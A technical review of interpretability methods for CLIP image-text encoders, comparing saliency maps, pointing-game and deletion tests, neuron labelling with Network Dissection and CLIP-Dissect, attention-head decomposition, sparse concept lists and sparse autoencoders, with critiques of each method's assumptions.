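A noisy or misplaced saliency map can result from either the encoder or the method used to draw the map. Changing the method while keeping the encoder fixed can help separate the two. Gong and colleagues did this with the original CLIP ViT-B/16 in their pointing game on 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The map pointed at the object in 25.77% of the photographs with the simple gradient, 51.00% with Grad-CAM and 86.61% with Grad-ECLIP, a newer method designed for CLIP. The encoder can't explain these differences because it was the same for all three methods.

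### From a similarity score to a map

In what follows, $s$ is the similarity between the image and a fixed text. The simple gradient traces its slope back to the pixels.

Grad-CAM stops at a late layer. If $F_{jk}$ is entry $k$ of patch token $j$ at that layer and there are $n$ patches, the map is

$$H_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F_{jk}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{jk}}$$

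The average in $w_k$ works well for convolutional networks that end by averaging over all positions, because the gradient at the last layer is then the same at every position. In a ViT, tokens that receive more attention also receive larger gradients, so a few of them can determine the weights for the whole map.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses no gradients. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A^l$ over the heads, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

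$$R = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^2 \hat{A}^1, \qquad \hat{A}^l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A^l + I)$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the map. The text doesn't appear in the formula, so "dog" and "lawn" get the same map.

The relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) brings the text back in. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads $h$. Starting with $R = I$, it then updates $R$ from the first layer to the last:

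$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^l R, \qquad \bar{A}^l = \text{mean}_h \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{l,h}} \odot A^{l,h}\Big)$$

M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck), from Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, looks for the part of the image that CLIP can't do without. It takes the features $f$ at a chosen layer and replaces some of them with random noise $\varepsilon$, according to a mask $m$ with entries between 0 and 1:

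$$z = m \odot f + \sigma\,(1 - m) \odot \varepsilon$$

For every image, it then adjusts the mask to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(e_{\text{text}},\, u(z))\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $u(z)$ is the image embedding that the remaining layers compute from $z$. The first term rewards a match with the text. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to penalise features for being anything other than noise. The user chooses the layer, $\sigma$ and $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ enlarges the highlighted area.

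Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, start from the last attention layer. Its output at the class token is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight of patch $j$ and $v_j$ its value. With $g = \partial s/\partial o$, the similarity is roughly $\sum_j a_j\, g^\top v_j$, which gives a contribution for every patch. But CLIP's attention is so concentrated that a map of these contributions looks much like the attention map. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace $a_j$ with a softer weight:

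$$H_j = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_j\, g^\top v_j\big)$$

Grad-ECLIP computes $\lambda_j$ by rescaling the match score between the class token's query and the patch's key to run from 0 to 1. If four patches have match scores of 8, 4, 2 and 0, ordinary attention gives them 98%, 1.8%, 0.2% and 0.03% of the weight, while Grad-ECLIP gives them values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Grad-ECLIP also treats the layer's twelve attention heads as one.

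The derivative of $s$ with respect to $a_j$ is $g^\top v_j$, so the original contribution $a_j\, g^\top v_j$ is attention multiplied by its gradient, as in Chefer's method. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) makes a similar argument and builds an attention-based version meant to give the same maps. The large differences between Grad-ECLIP's results and Chefer's must then come from Grad-ECLIP's softer weights, merged heads and use of a single layer.

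### One encoder, nine methods

Zhao and colleagues ran the pointing game on the same photographs, also with CLIP's ViT-B/16, but tested more saliency methods. The last two columns show the results of their deletion and insertion tests, explained below.

| Method | Pointing game (Gong) | Pointing game (Zhao) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 25.8% | – | – | – |
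| Last-layer attention | – | 12.2% | 38.3% | 24.9% |
| Attention rollout | – | 13.8% | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0% | 18.5% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| M2IB | – | 26.4% | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| MaskCLIP | – | 40.4% | 28.5% | 33.4% |
| Chefer's method | – | 47.1% | 33.6% | 36.1% |
| CLIP Surgery | – | 57.6% | 31.2% | 38.3% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6% | 89.0% | 24.6% | 38.4% |

The two groups nearly agree on Grad-ECLIP but are more than 32 points apart on Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests how this could happen, because the name covers several different calculations. Zhao and colleagues took gradients of the plain similarity at the output of the second-to-last layer. Another version for CLIP uses the first normalisation step of the last layer, and explains a label's probability $p_c$ among several labels instead of its similarity $s_c$. The gradient is then proportional to

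$$\nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k$$

which removes whatever raises the similarity to every label alike, much as CLIP Surgery's subtraction does. It is unclear which choice caused the gap in the pointing game.

The result also depends on which score is being explained. When Gong and colleagues replaced the text similarity with the output of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings, Grad-CAM's result fell from 51.0% to 33.3%, while the simple gradient's result rose only slightly, from 25.8% to 27.8%.

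Neither paper gives the score of a random point, which would equal the average share of the photograph that the object fills. On average, 31% of the simple gradient's total brightness lay on the object. If the brightness were spread evenly over the photograph, this percentage would equal the object's share of the area, so chance may be around 30%. If so, the simple gradient is no better than chance at picking a point on the object, and rollout is far worse. High-norm tokens in the background could explain this.

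Grad-ECLIP's result shows that the unmodified encoder holds enough information to find the object in nearly nine out of ten of these photographs. A bad map from the simple gradient method is therefore no evidence that CLIP has failed to represent the dog or connect it with the word, and at least part of the difficulty in explaining CLIP comes from the saliency method.

Grad-ECLIP's advantage may be smaller in crowded scenes. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, compared nine methods on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe a single object. With captions that fitted the image, the overlap between map and object was 8.9% for Grad-CAM, 13.5% for Grad-ECLIP, 14.2% for M2IB and 16.3% for their own method. Measuring overlap is harsher than checking a single point, but Grad-ECLIP no longer stands out from the other methods.

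### The case for plain gradients

Gong and colleagues still prefer to judge CLIP by simple gradients and Grad-CAM. They argue that these methods use gradients as they are, so a better map must come from a better network rather than from "intricate manipulations of the saliency maps".

Zhao and colleagues' own experiments partly support this objection. When Grad-ECLIP uses CLIP's real attention weights instead of the softened ones, its map looks like the last-layer attention map, which locates the object in only 12.2% of photographs. When the twelve heads are kept separate, the map also highlights some of the object's surroundings. Zhao and colleagues merge the heads to remove this extra highlighting, but CLIP itself has twelve heads, and the Waterbirds experiment showed that it uses backgrounds, so the merged map may leave out regions that CLIP relies on.

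The method's derivation also adds up contributions from every layer, but for images the method uses only the last one. On a COCO retrieval test, the insertion score minus the deletion score fell from 0.033 with one layer to −0.147 with all twelve. The use of a single layer is therefore justified by its results rather than by the derivation.

Other methods build in similar assumptions. M2IB rewards a match with the text whether or not the text fits the picture, and Huang and colleagues argue that this forces it to explain even mismatched captions. Their remedy estimates how reliable each image-text pair is and relaxes the match when reliability is low. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) scores clusters of patches, and its maps for CLIP and SigLIP look more coherent than the scattered maps from other methods. But a map made of clusters would probably look coherent even if the encoder behaved erratically.

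The simple gradient has the advantage of depending only on the function the network computes, so speckle in CLIP's gradient map is a real property of CLIP. A Grad-CAM map also depends on the choice of layer, and the 32-point gap shows how much such choices can matter.

But the simple gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in pixels. This makes it the fairest of these tests for input smoothness and a poor test of whether CLIP relies on the dog. Testing that requires measuring how the output changes when the dog is removed.

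### Removing pixels and asking CLIP again

In the deletion test, Zhao and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in the order given by each map, 0.5% at a time for 100 steps. After each step, they recorded how often CLIP still chose the correct category. The average accuracy over all steps is low if the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels that CLIP needs, so lower is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better.

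Grad-ECLIP has the lowest deletion score in the table and ties with CLIP Surgery on insertion. Its lead is more impressive than it looks because the test stops halfway, so an insertion image contains at most half the pixels and the matching deletion image at least half. A random map would therefore score lower on insertion than on deletion. Grad-ECLIP scores higher on insertion (38.4%) than on deletion (24.6%), so whatever the method assumes, the few pixels it ranks highest matter more to CLIP's answer than all the rest.

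The deletion test can rank saliency methods differently from the pointing game. CLIP Surgery finds the object more often than MaskCLIP, but MaskCLIP does better on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP Surgery giving nearly the same high value to the whole object, so that deletion doesn't remove the most important pixels first.

The comparison omits the simple gradient, and adding it would not be entirely fair. Grad-ECLIP's map has one value for each patch, enlarged to the size of the photograph, so deletion removes whole regions. Deletion based on the gradient's speckled map would remove scattered pixels and leave the dog recognisable for longer. Averaging the gradient over each patch first would make the two methods easier to compare. Photographs with holes in them also differ from CLIP's training images, so the holes themselves may cause part of the drop in accuracy. The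 reported significance levels are too optimistic because they are calculated as if the 100 steps of each curve were separate observations, although each step changes only 0.5% of the pixels.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's maps. Everyone guessed without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

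### Retraining without the marked pixels

Wang and colleagues included the simple gradient in their tests on CLIP's ViT-B/32. Their version of remove-and-retrain replaces the highest-ranked quarter of each image with its average colour and fine-tunes CLIP on the result. It then measures how much higher the contrastive loss on unmodified images is than after fine-tuning on the originals. A larger difference gives the map a better score. A simpler test multiplies each image by its saliency map and counts how often the similarity with the caption rises.

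They used 2,000 pairs from a web dataset, and 500 chest X-rays with a CLIP model adapted to radiology.

| Method | Similarity rises (web) | Increase in loss (web) | Increase in loss (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 17.8% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Simple gradient | 23.0% | 6.9% | 25.5% |
| Chefer's method | 37.4% | 7.7% | 24.4% |
| M2IB | 41.6% | 10.6% | 38.7% |

The simple gradient does better than Grad-CAM in every column, the reverse of the pointing game results. On X-rays it also does slightly better than Chefer's method. So its speckled map seems to contain information about what CLIP uses, though people can't read it.

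Fine-tuning on speckled images and testing on clean ones could raise the loss simply because the two kinds of image look different, and the paper gives no score for random pixels to rule this out. Grad-CAM may have done worse because of a poor choice of layer. M2IB's lead is the least certain part of the result, because Wang and colleagues warn that its maps are sensitive to its settings and recommend choosing those settings with this same retraining score.

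Rankings also change between versions of the test. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on web images, M2IB scored 49.0 and Grad-CAM 57.0 on one retraining measure, but M2IB scored 68.2 and Grad-CAM 57.3 on another. We can't pick the most faithful method from these results, but they give us reason not to treat the simple gradient as pure noise, or to assume that a map is more faithful because it locates the object.

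### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector can draw a convincing outline of a dog without using the network at all. To catch saliency methods whose maps depend little on the network, Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 replacing its weights with random ones and checking that the map changes. Wang and colleagues ran this test for M2IB on CLIP, randomizing the weights from the last layer to the first, and the maps changed. They show the maps but give no score for how much they changed.

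*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A noisy map passes easily because two unrelated noise patterns look different, so passing would be weak evidence for the simple gradient. Similarity scores can also make a map wrongly appear to fail. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids SSIM, which Gong and colleagues used in their noise test, because parts of the input's structure survive randomisation and can keep the similarity deceptively high.

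"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) also proposed a stricter check, in which a network trained on shuffled labels should give different maps than one trained on the true labels. For CLIP, this would mean retraining with shuffled captions, which nobody seems to have done.

### Crediting pairs of patches and words

All the maps so far explain the image's similarity to the whole text. For "a dog next to a bicycle", they can highlight both objects without showing which word matches which object. Second-order methods score each pair of image patch and word.

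Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, compare the image $a$ and text $b$ with a black image $r_a$ and an empty text $r_b$. The score for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big) (b - r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the derivative of entry $k$ of the image embedding with respect to feature $i$, averaged along a straight line from the black image to the real one, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the corresponding average for text. The scores add up to the similarity if the black image and the empty text contribute nothing to it.

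Averaging the derivatives works well when a function is rough. In the earlier example of a pixel with a ripple, the slope at a single point was a poor guide to the underlying trend of 0.1, but the average slope from black to white is 0.101. This suggests that a method can give a sensible map for a function with noisy gradients without smoothing the function. Moeller and colleagues apply the formula to a late layer to save computation, so their results don't test this at the level of pixels.

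One saliency method, applied to OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO, placed the highest-scoring patch for a word inside the right object's box in 79.0% of cases. Interaction-CAM, a gradient-based alternative, did so in 54.6%. Directly comparing the final patch tokens with the word tokens, a method closely related to the ordinary similarity map, did so in 21.4%.

They also deleted patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of CLIP's similarity score, with random deletion as a baseline. Their method scored 16.3 and random deletion 20.5, where lower is better. Interaction-CAM scored 21.0, slightly worse than random, even though it often highlights the right object. The direct comparison of tokens scored 24.0, so deleting the patches it ranked highest lowered CLIP's similarity score less than deleting random patches did. This is good evidence that a high score for the background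 in such a map doesn't mean that CLIP relies on the background.

FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, avoids gradients altogether. It hides random sets of patches and words, records the similarity $\nu(M)$ for each set $M$ that remains visible, and fits the sum

$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

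where $e_{ij}$ is the credit for a pair. Every patch and word stays visible with probability $p$. A high $p$ keeps the images closer to normal photographs, and the best value depends on how much of the input a later test removes.

Baniecki and colleagues combined up to four ImageNet pictures into one image and checked whether each object's name had positive links to the right picture and negative links to the others. With four objects and a ViT-B/32, FIxLIP scored 0.85 at $p = 0.7$, while Grad-ECLIP and Chefer's method scored 0.28, barely above the random score of 0.25. Those two methods fail mostly because they produce a single map for the whole text, which can't assign different places to different words. FIxLIP's success is more informative because it shows that CLIP's similarity responds in an orderly way when whole patches are removed, regardless of its gradient at individual pixels.

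One of their examples shows why a correct explanation can miss the object. For a picture of a doll hanging between parking meters, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". The pointing game would count this as an error by the saliency method, although CLIP made the error.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for pair scores by deriving them from existing single-map methods. In one example, "york" links to both dogs in a picture, but the full "yorkshire" links only to the Yorkshire terrier.

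Results also vary with the encoder when the method stays fixed. Moeller and colleagues applied their method to a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, another set of web images, and the pointing score on COCO was 63.3% instead of 79.0%. After five epochs of fine-tuning on COCO with the usual contrastive loss, it rose to 83.2%. The architecture was the same throughout, and the loss still treated every other caption in the batch as wrong. False negatives may still contribute, because batches of 64 contain far fewer of them than CLIP's original batches of 32,768. But the simplest explanation is that the encoder had adapted to the kinds of scenes in the test, which is neither of the two causes that Gong and colleagues name.

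## What concepts can be found inside the encoder

Saliency maps locate evidence in a photograph, but they don't show what the encoder's neurons respond to. To find out, Gong and colleagues count concept detectors, which are neurons whose activation follows one concept that people can name. They describe the number of detectors in CLIP as "limited" in their introduction, but their comparison with another network is more favourable to CLIP than that word suggests.

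### Two ways to label a neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses images that people have labelled. Its image collection, Broden, combines several datasets and covers more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark which pixels show the concept.

A neuron in a convolutional network has one value for each position on a coarse grid. The method runs all the pictures through the network and finds the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the picture and marks the places above that value. If $M_k(x)$ is the area marked for neuron $k$ in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is their overlap across the whole collection:

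$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The neuron counts as a detector of its best concept if this score exceeds 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low, and notes that even the best examples in the paper score only 0.30. Scores are low partly because a neuron that marks 0.5% of the total area can't score above 0.10 for a concept that covers 5% of it, even if the neuron marks only that concept. But the critique also points out that a high overlap doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. Testing that would require removing the neuron and measuring the effect.

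Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replace the human labels with a CLIP model. The method records a neuron's average activation for every picture in a collection, then looks for the word whose CLIP scores match those activations best. If $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to word $t_m$ for picture $x_i$, neuron $k$ gets the word with the highest score

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + w_{ik}\,(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\big) - \log p(t_m)$$

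Here $w_{ik}$ is the assumed chance that picture $i$ is an example of the neuron's concept. It falls from 0.998 for the picture with the strongest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The last term penalises words that fit the top-activating pictures of many neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron corresponds to a known category. Choosing from the 1,000 category names, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of these neurons correctly, compared with 16% when it used plain cosine similarity instead of the score above. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so crowd workers rated the labels CLIP-Dissect gave them. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words.

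The labels usually fitted pictures in the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations, but many pictures in the top 1% or 5% were only loosely connected to the label. The method also has trouble with backgrounds, and it completely missed the meaning of one neuron in an early layer that responds to white backgrounds.

### CLIP compared with a network trained on labels

Gong and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to the last-layer neurons of CLIP and of a network trained on ImageNet's category labels, using the Broden pictures and 20,000 English words. CLIP's neurons matched the words assigned to them more closely. The comparison covered a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a ViT-L.

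This is some evidence against the claim that false negatives make CLIP hard to interpret. The network trained on labels was never trained to push an image away from a caption that fitted it, yet its neurons followed concepts less well than CLIP's. False negatives could still have harmed CLIP, because it also learned from far more varied images and words, which may have outweighed the harm.

The result agrees with an earlier study of CLIP's ResNets, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) inspected neurons by hand, looking at the pictures and words that activated each one most. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable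 neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

Many of these neurons are multimodal, meaning they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, and to a picture of the word "spider". Others respond to emotions, regions of the world, art styles or the number of objects in a picture. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

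Different CLIP models have dedicated neurons for different concepts. Goh and colleagues found that chance partly determines which public figures get one. They also found that Donald Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model they examined. CLIP represents most people it recognises by combinations of neurons.

The 76% figure doesn't show that CLIP is easier to interpret than other networks, because Goh and colleagues didn't rate an ordinary classifier in the same way. Oikarinen and Weng classed 77.8% of the neurons in an ImageNet ResNet-50 as interpretable, but they used a different standard.

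### CLIP as its own judge

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to decide what a neuron means, which becomes circular when the neuron belongs to CLIP. In a ViT, the score of a word is a weighted sum of the neurons in question. If $z_k$ is neuron $k$ of the final class token after normalisation, $P$ the projection matrix and $v_c$ the embedding of word $c$, then

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{\|P z(x)\|} \sum_k \big(P^\top v_c\big)_k\, z_k(x)$$

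When the same CLIP model supplies both the neurons and the word scores, a neuron can correlate with a word even if it represents no concept. Suppose that a ViT-B's 768 neurons vary independently and that every word puts random weights on them. A neuron's correlation with a typical word would have a magnitude of about 0.04, but its correlation with the best of 20,000 words would be about 0.14. A network trained on labels doesn't get this advantage, because its neurons aren't used to compute the word scores. Computing the scores with a different CLIP model would weaken the link between neurons and scores but might not remove it, since models trained on similar captions are likely to make similar associations.

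CLIP-Dissect's labels depend heavily on CLIP. When Oikarinen and Weng ran the method on a collection of images with no pictures of dogs, it still named the right breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. This worked only because CLIP scored the breed's name as a slightly better match for some of these images than for others. They acknowledge that the method works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well.

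Goh and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling neurons by hand, so the circularity can't explain all of CLIP's apparent structure, though it could explain some of its lead over the other network. Network Dissection would be a fairer test, because its labels come from people. Gong and colleagues ran it on CLIP's ViT-B, but they used it to compare a cat detector's activation maps before and after fine-tuning.

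### Why concepts need not line up with neurons

A more basic limitation of counting detectors is that a low count doesn't show that a network lacks concepts, which may lie along directions that combine many neurons. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of its last convolutional layer, so that each new neuron was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though no information was lost, because the next layer could undo the rotation and produce exactly the same outputs.

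CLIP's loss gives its embedding no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. If a matrix $Q$ rotates all image and text embeddings together, every similarity stays the same:

$$(Qu)^\top (Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\, v = u^\top v$$

An embedding with a separate entry for "dog" and one that spreads "dog" over all its entries can therefore have the same loss. Other parts of training, such as activation functions inside the network, may still favour individual neurons. The symmetry would remain even without false negatives.

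*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features from contrastive learning as often highly polysemantic, with one feature responding to several concepts. Its image experiments used a variant of contrastive learning that allows only non-negative embedding entries and can produce features with a single meaning. This restriction largely removes the freedom to rotate the embeddings, because most rotations would make some entries negative.

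OpenAI's researchers found a likely example of a concept without its own neuron. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in the model's activations or in some more complicated arrangement.

### Attention heads with a theme

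Gandelsman and colleagues looked for such directions by splitting the image embedding into the contributions of different parts of a ViT. Because each layer adds its output to what came before, the embedding is a sum. Leaving out normalisation again, it is

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{\text{class}} + \sum_{l,h,j} c_{j,l,h} + \sum_l P\,[\text{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{\text{class}}$$

where $c_{j,l,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ reads from token $j$ and writes to the class token, projected into the space shared with texts. Every term can therefore be compared directly with a sentence.

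They first checked which terms matter in OpenCLIP models. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet, so that these no longer varied with the image. Zero-shot accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.0% for a ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% for a ViT-L/14. Replacing the attention layers' contributions in the same way made little difference until they reached the last four layers, which contain 64 heads in the ViT-L.

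To describe a head, their algorithm TextSpan starts with its outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for $K$ images and a large pool of sentences written by ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose embedding $r$ captures the most variation:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \text{Var}_k\big(c_k^\top r\big)$$

It then removes the direction $r^*$ from all the outputs and remaining sentences, and repeats, so each new sentence accounts for variation that the earlier ones missed.

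Besides the head for shapes, the ViT-L has heads whose sentences are mostly about colours, letters, counting, textures or animals. The top sentences for another head include "Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". A head like this could let CLIP recognise San Francisco without a neuron for it, though Goh's team studied a different model.

TextSpan returns a list of sentences for every head, whether or not the head has a theme, and someone has to decide what the sentences have in common. The Waterbirds experiment is better evidence that heads have themes, because removing the heads linked to backgrounds made CLIP rely less on the background. The method also ignores indirect effects. An MLP can add very little to the class token and still strongly affect later layers, as the few MLP neurons behind CLIP's high-norm tokens do.

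*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to more models and had ChatGPT name the property shared by each head's sentences, guided by five hand-labelled examples. It then scored how entangled each model's heads are, with lower scores meaning less entanglement. Among the original CLIP models, the ViT-L/14 scored 0.359, lower than the ViT-B/32 (0.437) and the ViT-B/16 (0.500). The OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 was also less entangled than the smaller OpenCLIP models. However, Gong and colleagues found the larger encoder's gradient maps harder to read.

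### Embeddings as lists of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole image embedding as a short weighted list of words and phrases. The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after some filtering. Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept's embedding.

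If $z$ is the resulting image vector and the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, SpLiCE looks for weights $w$ that reproduce $z$ with as few words as possible. In the form given by *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), with SpLiCE's requirement that no weight be negative, the problem is

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|z - Cw\|^2 + \lambda \sum_m w_m$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words, partly because people struggle with longer explanations. They rule out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no clear opposite.

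The method assumes that CLIP's embedding of several concepts is close to a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to reproduce the combined image's embedding from those of the separate pictures. On ImageNet, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the true embedding. For two captions joined together, the similarity was 0.88.

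Some of this agreement comes from the offset shared by all of CLIP's image embeddings. In the ViT-B/32 that Levi and Gilboa studied, two typical photographs have a cosine similarity of about 0.47. At that level, adding the embeddings of two unrelated pictures, with weights of 0.32 each, would give a vector with a similarity of about 0.55 to the embedding of a third. The measured 0.76 is clearly higher, so CLIP is roughly additive, but 42% of the embedding's squared length remains unexplained.

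SpLiCE has a similar weakness. Its word lists perform nearly as well as the original embeddings in zero-shot classification, but their cosine similarity with those embeddings is low. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the semantic content and loses only non-semantic details, such as lighting or camera angle. Zero-shot classification can't establish this, because it also compares images with words. Information that a short list of words doesn't express, including where an object is, could be lost without much effect on the score.

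SpLiCE's lists can still be useful. For CIFAR-100, they showed that pictures of women often contained swimwear, which a classifier could wrongly learn to rely on to identify women.

### Sparse autoencoders

A fixed vocabulary can't reveal a concept that has no common name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions instead. It is a small network trained to compress and rebuild the activations $x$ of another network. In a common form,

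$$h = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, h + b$$

where TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vector $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. There are usually many more features in $h$ than entries in $x$, but only a few are active for any one image. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it.

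Even a small reconstruction error can change CLIP's answers. If an SAE misses 10% of the squared length of a unit embedding, the missing part has a length of about 0.32. It could change the similarity with some caption by up to 0.32, but the correct caption may score only a few hundredths higher than the next best one. Low error doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. One SAE might have separate features for dogs and beaches, while another trained from a different random start has a feature for dogs on beaches. Both could reconstruct the same embeddings well. A convincing study would therefore report the error, its effect on CLIP's answers, and how many features reappear when training is repeated.

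*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tests whether features that look clean also matter. It trained SAEs with 10, 32 or 64 active features on embeddings from several models, including CLIP's ViT-B/32, and then trained a linear classifier on the SAE features. For a given category, it deleted the features with the largest classifier weights and measured the loss of accuracy. These weights don't depend on how clean a feature looks, so the test can fairly compare a feature's cleanness with its importance. This partly answers the objection to Network Dissection, but the test shows what the added classifier uses, which may differ from what CLIP uses when it compares images with text.

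A feature's name may also leave out something important about it. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes describing features by their information scope as well as by their meaning, and measures scope in several CLIP encoders with a Contextual Dependency Score. This makes sense for a ViT because a patch token can carry information from far outside its own patch.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes CLIP's own embeddings sparse, so it needs no separate autoencoder. During contrastive training, it projects the embeddings into a space with many more dimensions and forces most entries to be zero. The resulting features are about as interpretable as those of an SAE. According to the paper, they still perform well on other tasks, unlike SAE features, and they apply to both images and text, whereas most SAEs for CLIP learn from the image encoder alone.

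*Sparse CLIP* makes the features easier to interpret by changing the form of the embedding, while still training contrastively on images and captions. Contrastive training alone therefore doesn't explain why CLIP's features are hard to interpret.

### What a sum of concepts leaves out

A list such as "car, ball, red, black" doesn't specify which object is red. Connecting attributes with the right objects is called binding, and CLIP is bad at it. *Is CLIP ideal?* argues that the geometry of a joint space of unit vectors prevents any model of CLIP's kind from doing better.

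The paper sets four conditions for such a space. The first requires images to be closer to the names of objects they contain than to the names of other objects, and pictures of the same object to stay close when its colour or position changes. The other three concern binding, spatial relations and negation. According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of the four, but each proof shows only that the first condition conflicts with one of the others.

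The argument about binding begins with an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$. The paper looks for the embedding that is as similar as possible to both objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out, the answer points along the sum $i(x) + i(y)$, where $i$ stands for the image embedding. An attribute $a$ with text embedding $t(a)$ shifts an object slightly:

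$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a)$$

A picture of a red car and a black ball then has an embedding proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x) + i(y)\big) + p\, t(a) + q\, t(b)$$

A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, so CLIP could not tell the two pictures apart.

The weak step is the choice of the best possible embedding for two objects. The stated condition only requires the objects in the picture to score higher than the others, so other embeddings can satisfy it too. Suppose the space has a direction $b_\perp$ at right angles to all the vectors above. Adding $\varepsilon\, b_\perp$ to the embedding for the red car and black ball, and subtracting it from the embedding for the black car and red ball, separates the two pictures. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the objects still score highest. Giving each caption the same extra component as its picture would match each picture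 with its own caption.

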